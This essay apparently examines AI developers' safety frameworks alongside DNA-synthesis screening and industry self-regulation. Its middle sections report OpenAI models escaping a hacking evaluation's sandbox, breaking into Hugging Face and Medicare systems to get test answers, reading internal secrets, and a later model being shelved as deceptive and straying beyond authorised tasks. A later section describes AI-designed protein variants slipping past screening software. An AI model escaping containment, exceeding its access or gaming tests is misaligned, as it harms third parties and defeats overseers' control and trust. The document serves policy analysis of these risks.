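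Google's case is less clear. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems, which then scored 84.6 per cent on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had also run further tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Even if it had, Google may have kept its promise to test, but the public had no way of knowing for seven days.

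In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments that it had committed to publish, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Critics had made similar complaints about missing reports in earlier years, but such failures can now violate California law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers far too small to deter a company that investors valued at $730 billion early in the year.

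### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had placed at the High level for cyberattacks. For such a model, the table of requirements in OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, before large-scale internal use. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

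The text gives OpenAI limited support. The table mentions long-range autonomy in the column describing the risk, but not as a condition in the column listing the safeguards. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, also concluded that the requirement was not ambiguous. No independent body existed to settle the matter before the release.

According to that description, a model able to get around sandboxing (confining software to a sealed environment) or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track all the other risks. Roughly this happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI (2026) announced the following week that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with their usual refusals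 turned down. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises a technical report that OpenAI published in late August. The models had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles by improper means.

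It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its framework. The framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, and a test run may not count as deployment. It also required the company to measure the full extent of a model's abilities, which is why OpenAI had switched off the protections included in customers' versions. The safety of such a test depends on containment, which the framework covered in much less detail than the conditions for release. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate in 2025. On the evidence so far, OpenAI looks more to have made a weak promise than to have clearly broken one. If it had accepted its critics' stricter reading in February, it would at least have had to prepare for a model that misbehaved inside the company.

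OpenAI first said the main lesson was that security must keep pace with what models can do. On 18 August, the company admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every run in which models could use tools. It said it would revise the framework. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's AI safety law did not cover the intrusion because the governor had vetoed a broader bill and signed a narrower one. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called that a mistake.

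### The Medicare breach and the warnings inside OpenAI

In June, a month before the Hugging Face announcement, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

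OpenAI's framework is little help in judging this breach because it covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An intrusion with minor effects falls far below that. OpenAI made a more relevant promise on 28 July, after the Hugging Face incident. It said that it was finding a small number of other cases in which its models had got into accounts on outside services, and that it would keep notifying the owners directly. Australia did not hear of the Medicare breach for at least another month, whether or not OpenAI had already found it.

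On 29 September, The New York Times published *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the intrusions, two employees had emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, so this part of the story is well supported. The claim that no extra security followed is based on the two employees' accounts. Outside researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI had initially ignored their reports of security flaws, some of which exposed users' chats. Basu noted that OpenAI signed Trump's accord on the day the article appeared.

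OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly on flaws that researchers find. He accepted that the company needed to improve faster. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article.

Overruling the two employees did not necessarily break the framework either, since OpenAI's leaders can reject even the Safety Advisory Group's advice. But the emails weaken the argument that companies should regulate themselves because they know their own operations best. OpenAI's admission in August that its monitoring had gaps suggests the two employees were right, but their knowledge made no difference because the company put the release date first. Braithwaite found that companies treated their compliance staff in much the same way.

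Other former staff have made similar complaints. David Robinson, who helped draft the framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases, resigned and wrote that OpenAI jumped from one launch to the next without the caution he thought necessary. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported this in *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). Three safety researchers whom the company dismissed that autumn alleged that it had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. People who leave a company on bad terms are not neutral witnesses. Robinson's account carries more weight because he worked on the promises and on the reports meant to show that OpenAI had kept them.

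### Evidence in the companies' favour

The framework did affect what OpenAI did later in the summer. After its August finding about Astra, the company extended monitoring to every use of that model with tools, and held back a significant amount of work on it until that work could meet a stricter security standard. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing needed for the work it covers. Such demanding measures suggest that the company took its framework seriously, although it adopted them after the intrusion.

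Much of what the public knows about the incidents also comes from the companies. Hugging Face caught the intruder, but OpenAI identified its own models as the source, and its report disclosed the ignored alarm and the faults in its training. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour and publish what they found. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's main rivals have reported break-ins by their own models too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen its AI safety law.

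Ranking companies by the failures they disclose is risky, because a company that didn't monitor its models would have none to report. OpenAI has reported more troubling incidents than its rivals, which may mean that its models behave worse, that it looks harder for problems, or that it publishes more of what it finds.

OpenAI's published record may still be far from complete. By mid-October it had described 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A month later, California sued the company. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI officials told the state of more than 80 occasions on which the company lost control of its agents during testing, and that it refused to give details of them all. The two counts may not use the same definition, but if they do, OpenAI had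 told the public about fewer than one in four of these cases.

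## What has voluntary screening of DNA orders achieved?

DNA synthesis companies started writing safety rules long before AI developers did, and the leading companies apply them using the same procedure. Outsiders can test this procedure by placing a suspicious order and seeing whether the DNA arrives, which has no close equivalent in AI. When researchers placed such orders in 2023, the DNA nearly always arrived.

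### How a company screens an order

A customer, usually a laboratory, sends the company a sequence of letters standing for nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA. If the company screens orders, its software first compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. The company also checks that the customer is a real person at a real institution with a plausible use for the material. Many matches are innocent, because vaccine researchers need DNA from dangerous viruses and harmless organisms share genes with harmful ones. A trained employee therefore reviews doubtful orders and may ask for more evidence, such as proof of biosafety approval. The company then fills or refuses the order, and may report it to the authorities.

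Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace voluntary screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had written screening software that companies could choose to use. In 2009, synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) to agree on common safeguards.

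The consortium's members follow a common protocol under which they compare the full sequence of every gene order with a shared database of regulated pathogens, check who the customer is, and keep their records for at least eight years. In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 20688-2, a technical standard for making synthetic genes and checking their quality that also includes biosecurity screening. Adoption is voluntary, though buyers can require it in contracts and governments can require it by law.

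The consortium itself has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), counts providers instead, and estimates that roughly 80 per cent of commercial providers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. A consortium of large companies could hold more than 80 per cent of capacity even if far fewer than 80 per cent of providers screened.

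IFP does not ask for 100 per cent screening, because it thinks uncertainty about which companies screen can help deter misuse. If four in five companies screen and nobody publishes which ones do, a person with bad intentions who picks a supplier at random has a four-in-five chance of being checked, and perhaps reported to the police. This assumes that the checks work. Relying on uncertainty also makes disclosure more awkward than it is for AI frameworks, since a public list of companies that don't screen would help people trying to avoid checks.

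Companies that screen orders must buy or build software, pay staff to investigate matches, delay some legitimate orders and turn away some business. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* warned that screening would make up a growing part of a provider's costs as synthesis became cheaper. For example, if screening an order costs 2, it adds 2 per cent to an order that costs 100 to make, but 10 per cent to one that costs 20. A rival that doesn't screen can undercut a company that does by that amount, while the benefit of preventing an attack goes to everybody.

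Screening practices therefore vary among companies. In NTI's *Risky Business*, a panel said that the synthesis company Twist Bioscience screens every order and that some other companies are also rigorous, but that others take partial measures and some do not screen at all. The panel included James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at Twist and chairs the consortium's board.

### The precedent of Asilomar

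Biologists had tried writing their own rules once before. In 1974, researchers voluntarily halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the technique. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, and to put off the most dangerous experiments.

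The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. An institution that accepts NIH money for recombinant research must follow them in all such work, including projects funded by others, or risk losing the NIH money. Private companies that take no NIH money can choose whether to comply, and many have done so.

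Scientists wrote the first version of the Asilomar rules before anyone had come to harm, and people often cite this as proof that scientists can govern themselves. But the rules lasted with the backing of a funding agency, at a time when most of the researchers concerned depended on public money. The American system still works in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers only certain listed pathogens and toxins. The rest is a mixture of narrower laws, guidance and self-governance.

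### Test orders to 38 companies

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the best-known test of the DNA companies. In Senate testimony, Esvelt (2024) said his team, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. That virus killed more than 50 million people. The buyer gave a false name and employer, and had no connection with influenza research. Thirty-six of the companies shipped DNA, together sending enough to make the virus three times over.

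Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) adds that the supposed customer was an organisation that does no laboratory work and had no laboratory at its office address. Only one company recognised the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Twelve of the 13 consortium members in the test shipped, which implies that 24 of the 25 non-members did too. These failure rates, 92 and 96 per cent, are not meaningfully different with so few companies. Membership may still have mattered for cruder orders, which the test did not cover.

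The companies could have run their screening software on every order and still missed the match, because the researchers had lightly disguised the orders. The failed customer checks are harder to excuse, because an office without a laboratory should have raised questions whatever the sequence. The headline figure doesn't show whether the 12 members broke their promise to follow the consortium's protocol or whether they followed it and it was too weak to stop the orders. That difference matters here, as it does for the AI companies.

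The result is also getting old. The University of Nebraska Medical Center quotes the researchers as saying that they tested the practices of October 2023, before a round of new guidance and software. Esvelt also has a stake in the subject, because he helped create a free screening system called SecureDNA. But the design was simple, and a modest bias in the researchers could hardly have turned a good record into 36 failures out of 38.

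The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a research partnership, also planned to use this method in a programme for 2024 and 2025, announced in *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. It would send companies orders from different kinds of customers, for sequences of varying risk, and record how each company followed up. Its funder, Sentinel Bio, has set targets for the whole industry in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get, which rules out simply refusing every doubtful order.

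Outsiders cannot run a test like Esvelt's on most of an AI developer's promises. They can try to get dangerous answers from a public model, and many do, but they cannot test whether the company guards its weights, monitors its agents during internal tests or would delay a release when its framework requires it. DNA companies also screen for much the same dangers as one another, whereas each AI developer defines its own thresholds, so a DNA company's failure is easier to recognise. An outside test still needs care, and Esvelt's needed FBI approval.

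### Software against AI-designed proteins

A second line of research tests the screening software on its own. The software largely flags sequences that resemble known threats, but AI tools can now design proteins that differ from any in nature. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the software would miss such designs. They used AI to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 known dangerous proteins on a computer, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening tools.

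Thousands of the variants passed undetected. In the worst case, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, the software missed every variant of one toxin. The team then worked with the software's makers on an update, after which the tools flagged on average about 97 per cent of the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work as the originals did. The improvement was large, although the two figures are not directly comparable, since the first is the worst result for one toxin and the second is an average across many proteins.

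Nobody made the proteins, so the study cannot show how many would have been harmful. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the joint effort took ten months, during which the team kept the problem quiet, and that the update went to synthesis companies around the world. Several of the study's authors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. Their jobs gave them an interest in reporting success, but also help explain how the software was repaired before the public heard of the flaw. This is a best case for voluntary cooperation, because the problem was technical, the repair was fairly cheap, and no company lost customers by adopting it.

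A follow-up tested four of the updated tools on shorter pieces of DNA. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two reliably detected AI-altered sequences in fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, which exceeds the standard in the American government's framework. Upgraded versions of the other two also did better. The paper still calls for new methods, because software that looks for resemblance will have to keep catching up with what AI can design.

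The software study and Esvelt's test are consistent with each other, because screening tools can be excellent while companies handle customers poorly. Good software cannot do much in a company that does not use it, or where staff approve flagged orders without proper checks.

### The makers of biological AI models

The designs come from biological AI models, which learn from DNA or protein data instead of mainly from text. In March 2024 a group of protein designers published voluntary commitments, which well over a hundred scientists have since signed. Signatories promised, among other things, to assess the risks of their AI systems, to report worrying research, and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders.

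The last promise is the most concrete, and it places the safeguard with the DNA companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools have safeguards of their own. Some of the rest are probably harmless and need none. Many developers are university groups that release their models for anyone to download, and users can often remove a safeguard from a downloaded model.

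American policy has largely left these developers alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that the screening rules of November 2026 put duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the people who build design tools. A separate policy of July 2026 on dangerous biological research does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a hostile country. There is a reasonable argument for this approach, because a design on a screen cannot infect anybody and most of the research is useful. But it means that a great deal depends on the step where somebody turns a design into DNA.

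### From a voluntary code to a condition of funding

In April 2024, the White House first tried to use federal funding to promote screening. Under its framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the screening rules. Suppliers would largely declare their own compliance. The parts of the framework that affected suppliers were due to start on 26 April 2025.

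The federal screening requirements did not start on time. Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) say in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* that the government rescinded the framework in January 2025, although the health department's web page on it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*) later described it as awaiting revision or replacement. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to produce the new version within 90 days, with penalties for violations and steps to extend screening to buyers who take no federal money. It came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In the meantime, Hopkins and colleagues wrote, suppliers could only assume that the health department's voluntary guidance from 2023 still applied.

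The new policy is much tougher than the old one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the policy's requirements for suppliers. They must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, the same period as in the consortium's protocol. NIST will also test the screening systems and the suppliers with adversarial orders. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers.

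The penalties fall mainly on the buyers. A researcher who uses an unapproved supplier can lose funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to insist on approved suppliers, so screening helps suppliers win customers, though it also costs them money. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the arrangement makes compliance a condition of funding, but it adds an official check on the supplier.

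The policy has the same limit as the older arrangement. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. The policy says officials should encourage screening of all orders, but gives them no way to ensure it. It takes full effect only in October 2027, a later administration could revise it, and NIST's duties depend on funding.

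*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises in Chinese a report in *Science* in which scientists cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had a great deal to do quickly without assured funding. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers. He regretted that it covers only federally funded researchers and only orders above the 50-nucleotide cutoff. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not apply to benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy old machines back, but they don't have to. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals, since screening cannot block every route to a dangerous pathogen.

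Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers but does not compel them. The European Commission went further in December 2025, proposing a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA of concern or the machines to make it. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This is plausible for large exporters, but American rules would give a company with only local customers no reason to screen.

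### Why the leading providers want a law

The leading DNA companies have asked for government regulation, although firms in most industries adopt voluntary rules partly to avoid it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a June 2026 open letter, called on Congress to require screening for orders and synthesis machines. Its signatories included Diggans and the chief executives of Twist and Ansa Biotechnologies, another synthesis company. Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks had already endorsed a bill that would do this, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026).

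Their main reason is the cost difference. Hopkins and colleagues argue that the voluntary system "penalizes responsible actors who invest in safety", while other companies avoid the expense. A law would make every competitor pay for screening. It would also protect the careful companies' reputations, because an attack that used a careless rival's DNA would damage trust in the whole industry.

The same facts could also mean that companies support a mandate out of self-interest. A company that already has the software and staff loses little from a mandate, but a small entrant might struggle with the cost. Aclid, which also endorsed the bill, sells screening software. Hopkins lists capture, in which an industry bends the rules or rule-makers meant to restrain it towards its own interests, among the main risks of screening policy. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind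 also signed the letter, and a mandate on DNA suppliers would make their models less dangerous at another industry's expense.

The mandate can still be a good idea even though the companies would benefit from a stricter rule, and Esvelt and many independent biosecurity specialists also signed the letter. The greater risk of regulatory capture is in the details, such as which tests a supplier must pass and who gets to sell the software. A lenient test would protect established companies from cheaper rivals without making anybody much safer.

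Congress has considered several bills. The strongest for which a full text is available is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would make tests like Esvelt's a routine part of regulation, with audits and adversarial orders at random intervals. It would also create a confidential way to spot suspicious patterns across companies' orders, which no supplier can do alone. To limit the burden, it would allow quicker review for universities with good records and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. By contrast, the House has passed a bill that supports standards "without new federal mandates", according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*.

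| Measure | Who must comply | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy, November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, who must use approved suppliers | NIST tests screening systems and suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years' exclusion |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), pending | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States | Auditors, with random test orders | Up to $750,000 for a company and $500,000 for an individual |
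| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), passed by the House | Nobody; NIST would develop voluntary standards | Nobody | None |

Another bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, went to a House committee on 31 August 2026. NTI wants Congress to merge it with the Cotton and Klobuchar bill and to cover every supplier, whoever the customer is. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

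## Can self-regulation survive competition and the profit motive?

The leading DNA companies asked for a law partly because rivals that skip screening can undercut them. Critics of self-regulation think most industries end up with this problem, and that it is especially bad in AI.

Critics of self-regulation argue that a company exists to earn money for its owners, while most of the benefit of a safeguard goes to strangers. Its managers may want to be careful, but a careful company spends more, launches later and loses customers to less careful rivals. Investors may then replace the managers, or the company may shrink until its caution no longer matters. The pressure is also greatest when restraint would do the most good, because a model powerful enough to be dangerous is probably worth a lot of money. On this view, a firm keeps its safety rules only while they cost it little. Griffin (2023),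 in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, drew on the history of the internet and social media to argue that without penalties or a watchdog, the promise of AI safety was "nothing more than a handshake agreement".

### A race between two firms

A simple game shows how this can happen even when both companies would prefer to be careful. Suppose firms A and B sell competing models and each earns 10 if they split the market evenly. Safeguards cost a firm 3. A firm that drops its safeguards while its rival keeps them launches sooner and takes 4 of the rival's earnings. Each firm without safeguards creates an expected harm of 20. A disaster at one company would scare customers away from both, so 2 of that harm falls on A, 2 on B and 16 on the public. For simplicity, assume safeguards remove all the risk.

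| | B keeps its safeguards | B cuts its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguards | A earns 7, B earns 7 | A earns 1, B earns 12 |
| A cuts its safeguards | A earns 12, B earns 1 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A earns 5 more by cutting safety whatever B does (12 instead of 7 if B is careful, 6 instead of 1 if B is careless). The same is true for B, so the two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both cut safety and earn 6 each, although they would earn 7 each if both were careful, and the public bears an expected harm of 32.

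A careless firm gains 5 because it saves 3 on safeguards and is 4 better off in sales, but bears 2 in expected harm from its own carelessness. A change to the game removes the incentive to be careless only if it makes this net gain negative.

| Change to the game | Gain from cutting safety | Does the incentive remain? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | Yes |
| Safeguards become free but still delay the launch | 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 | Yes |
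| A careless firm can no longer take its rival's customers | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 | Yes |
| A fine of 20, with a one-in-ten chance of being caught | 3 + 4 − 2 − 2 = 3 | Yes |
| The same fine, with a one-in-two chance | 3 + 4 − 2 − 10 = −5 | No |
| Customers notice, and move 4 of business to the careful firm | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 | No |
| One firm's disaster would cripple both, costing each an expected 8 | 3 + 4 − 8 = −1 | No |

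In this example, a company with no rivals would still refuse a safeguard that costs 3 and saves it only 2, so ending the competition for customers would not solve the problem. The profit motive causes part of the problem on its own. The two rows on fines show why how well penalties work depends heavily on inspection.

Firms that compete repeatedly can also each promise to be careful for as long as the other is. A firm that cheats gains 5 at once, then loses 1 in every later round because both are careless. Cheating therefore leaves the firm worse off only if it cares about more than five later rounds and expects its rival to find out. An AI developer that thinks the next model could give it a permanent lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

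Both firms would also do better under a law that bound them equally, since 7 is more than 6. But the figures are invented, and real firms don't know their payoffs this precisely. Evidence from other industries gives a better idea of how strong the temptation is.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the following years the American public turned against the whole chemical industry. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that every member had to adopt. Nash found that trade associations imposed such programmes only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

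Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company had to cut its pollution. Members assessed their own progress each year. The association did not require outside checks and had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used federally required reports on toxic emissions, which let them compare members with non-members before and after the programme began. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership rose from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these large firms owned about a third of the facilities.

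The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they used each facility's size and branch of the industry to estimate its normal emissions, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. They had also started out dirtier than other companies of their size and type, which suggests that some joined to improve their reputation. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other firms.

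The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 members kept cutting at their old pace while non-members sped up, perhaps because the programme turned public attention towards them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and they may have improved in ways the study did not measure, such as preventing accidents. Still, this was a well-known programme in an industry with unusually good public data, and King and Lenox found no sign that it achieved its main aim.

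The result fits the game above. Lenox explained in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) that the cost of failing to self-regulate often falls on the whole industry, so an individual firm can leave the effort to others. The programme later became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

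### The nuclear institute

The American nuclear industry is the usual counterexample. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a detailed study of the institute, Joseph Rees concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

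One reason, suggested by Rees's title, is that after Three Mile Island every operator knew a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Few industries come so close to the last row of the table. There were also few operators, and King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between them. A company that spent money on safety had little reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival.

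The institute could also turn to a regulator with the power to shut plants down. It twice showed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, and in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. Poor grades from the institute also bring a smaller, more regular penalty, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

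This success is harder to prove than the failure of Responsible Care. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for their number to show a trend, and the federal agency tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the institute. Its example shows that self-regulation can work alongside a strong regulator, but gives little support for replacing the regulator with it.

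Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found something similar across a much wider range of businesses. They studied which American industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act improved after promising to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-policing worked worst at the facilities where the public needed it most.

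They also found that facilities followed through more often when they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. This complicates Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that industries regulate themselves best when they fear the state will step in. Both can be true if firms respond well to frequent inspection but make promises mainly for show when an official threatens them directly. For AI, this would favour giving inspectors routine access over summoning chief executives to sign a pledge after a scandal.

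### The pressure on AI companies

Anthropic's draft prospectus for its initial public offering, which Reuters saw in September 2026, shows how much a leading developer depends on growth. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, reported that the company had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion. It had also taken on $518 billion in obligations for computing and infrastructure, more than 100 times that year's revenue. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of the revenue, and many of the largest customers could cut their spending or leave.

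The commitments had grown to about $750 billion by the time Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company with fixed bills and customers who can leave has a strong reason not to launch late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

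Anthropic's conduct in September supports the same conclusion. Just after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. Wang describes the release as a response to the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The prospectus does not prove that the profit motive will defeat self-regulation, though. Companies list even remote risks in these documents, partly so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding them. Anthropic could also afford to delay a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had $131 billion on hand and had taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz was more troubled by the strategy, because Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI faster.

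Amodei answers the argument about competition with what he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic recruits people who like a particular safety practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. This is the row in the table where business moves to the careful firm. The mechanism is real because talented researchers are scarce, but it rewards only the practices that recruits can see and value. Amodei admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic then draws its rivals into a race on speed as well as a race on safety.

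### Two models held back

In the autumn of 2026 both leading companies delayed valuable work, which the simple version of the profit argument does not predict.

OpenAI acted first. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

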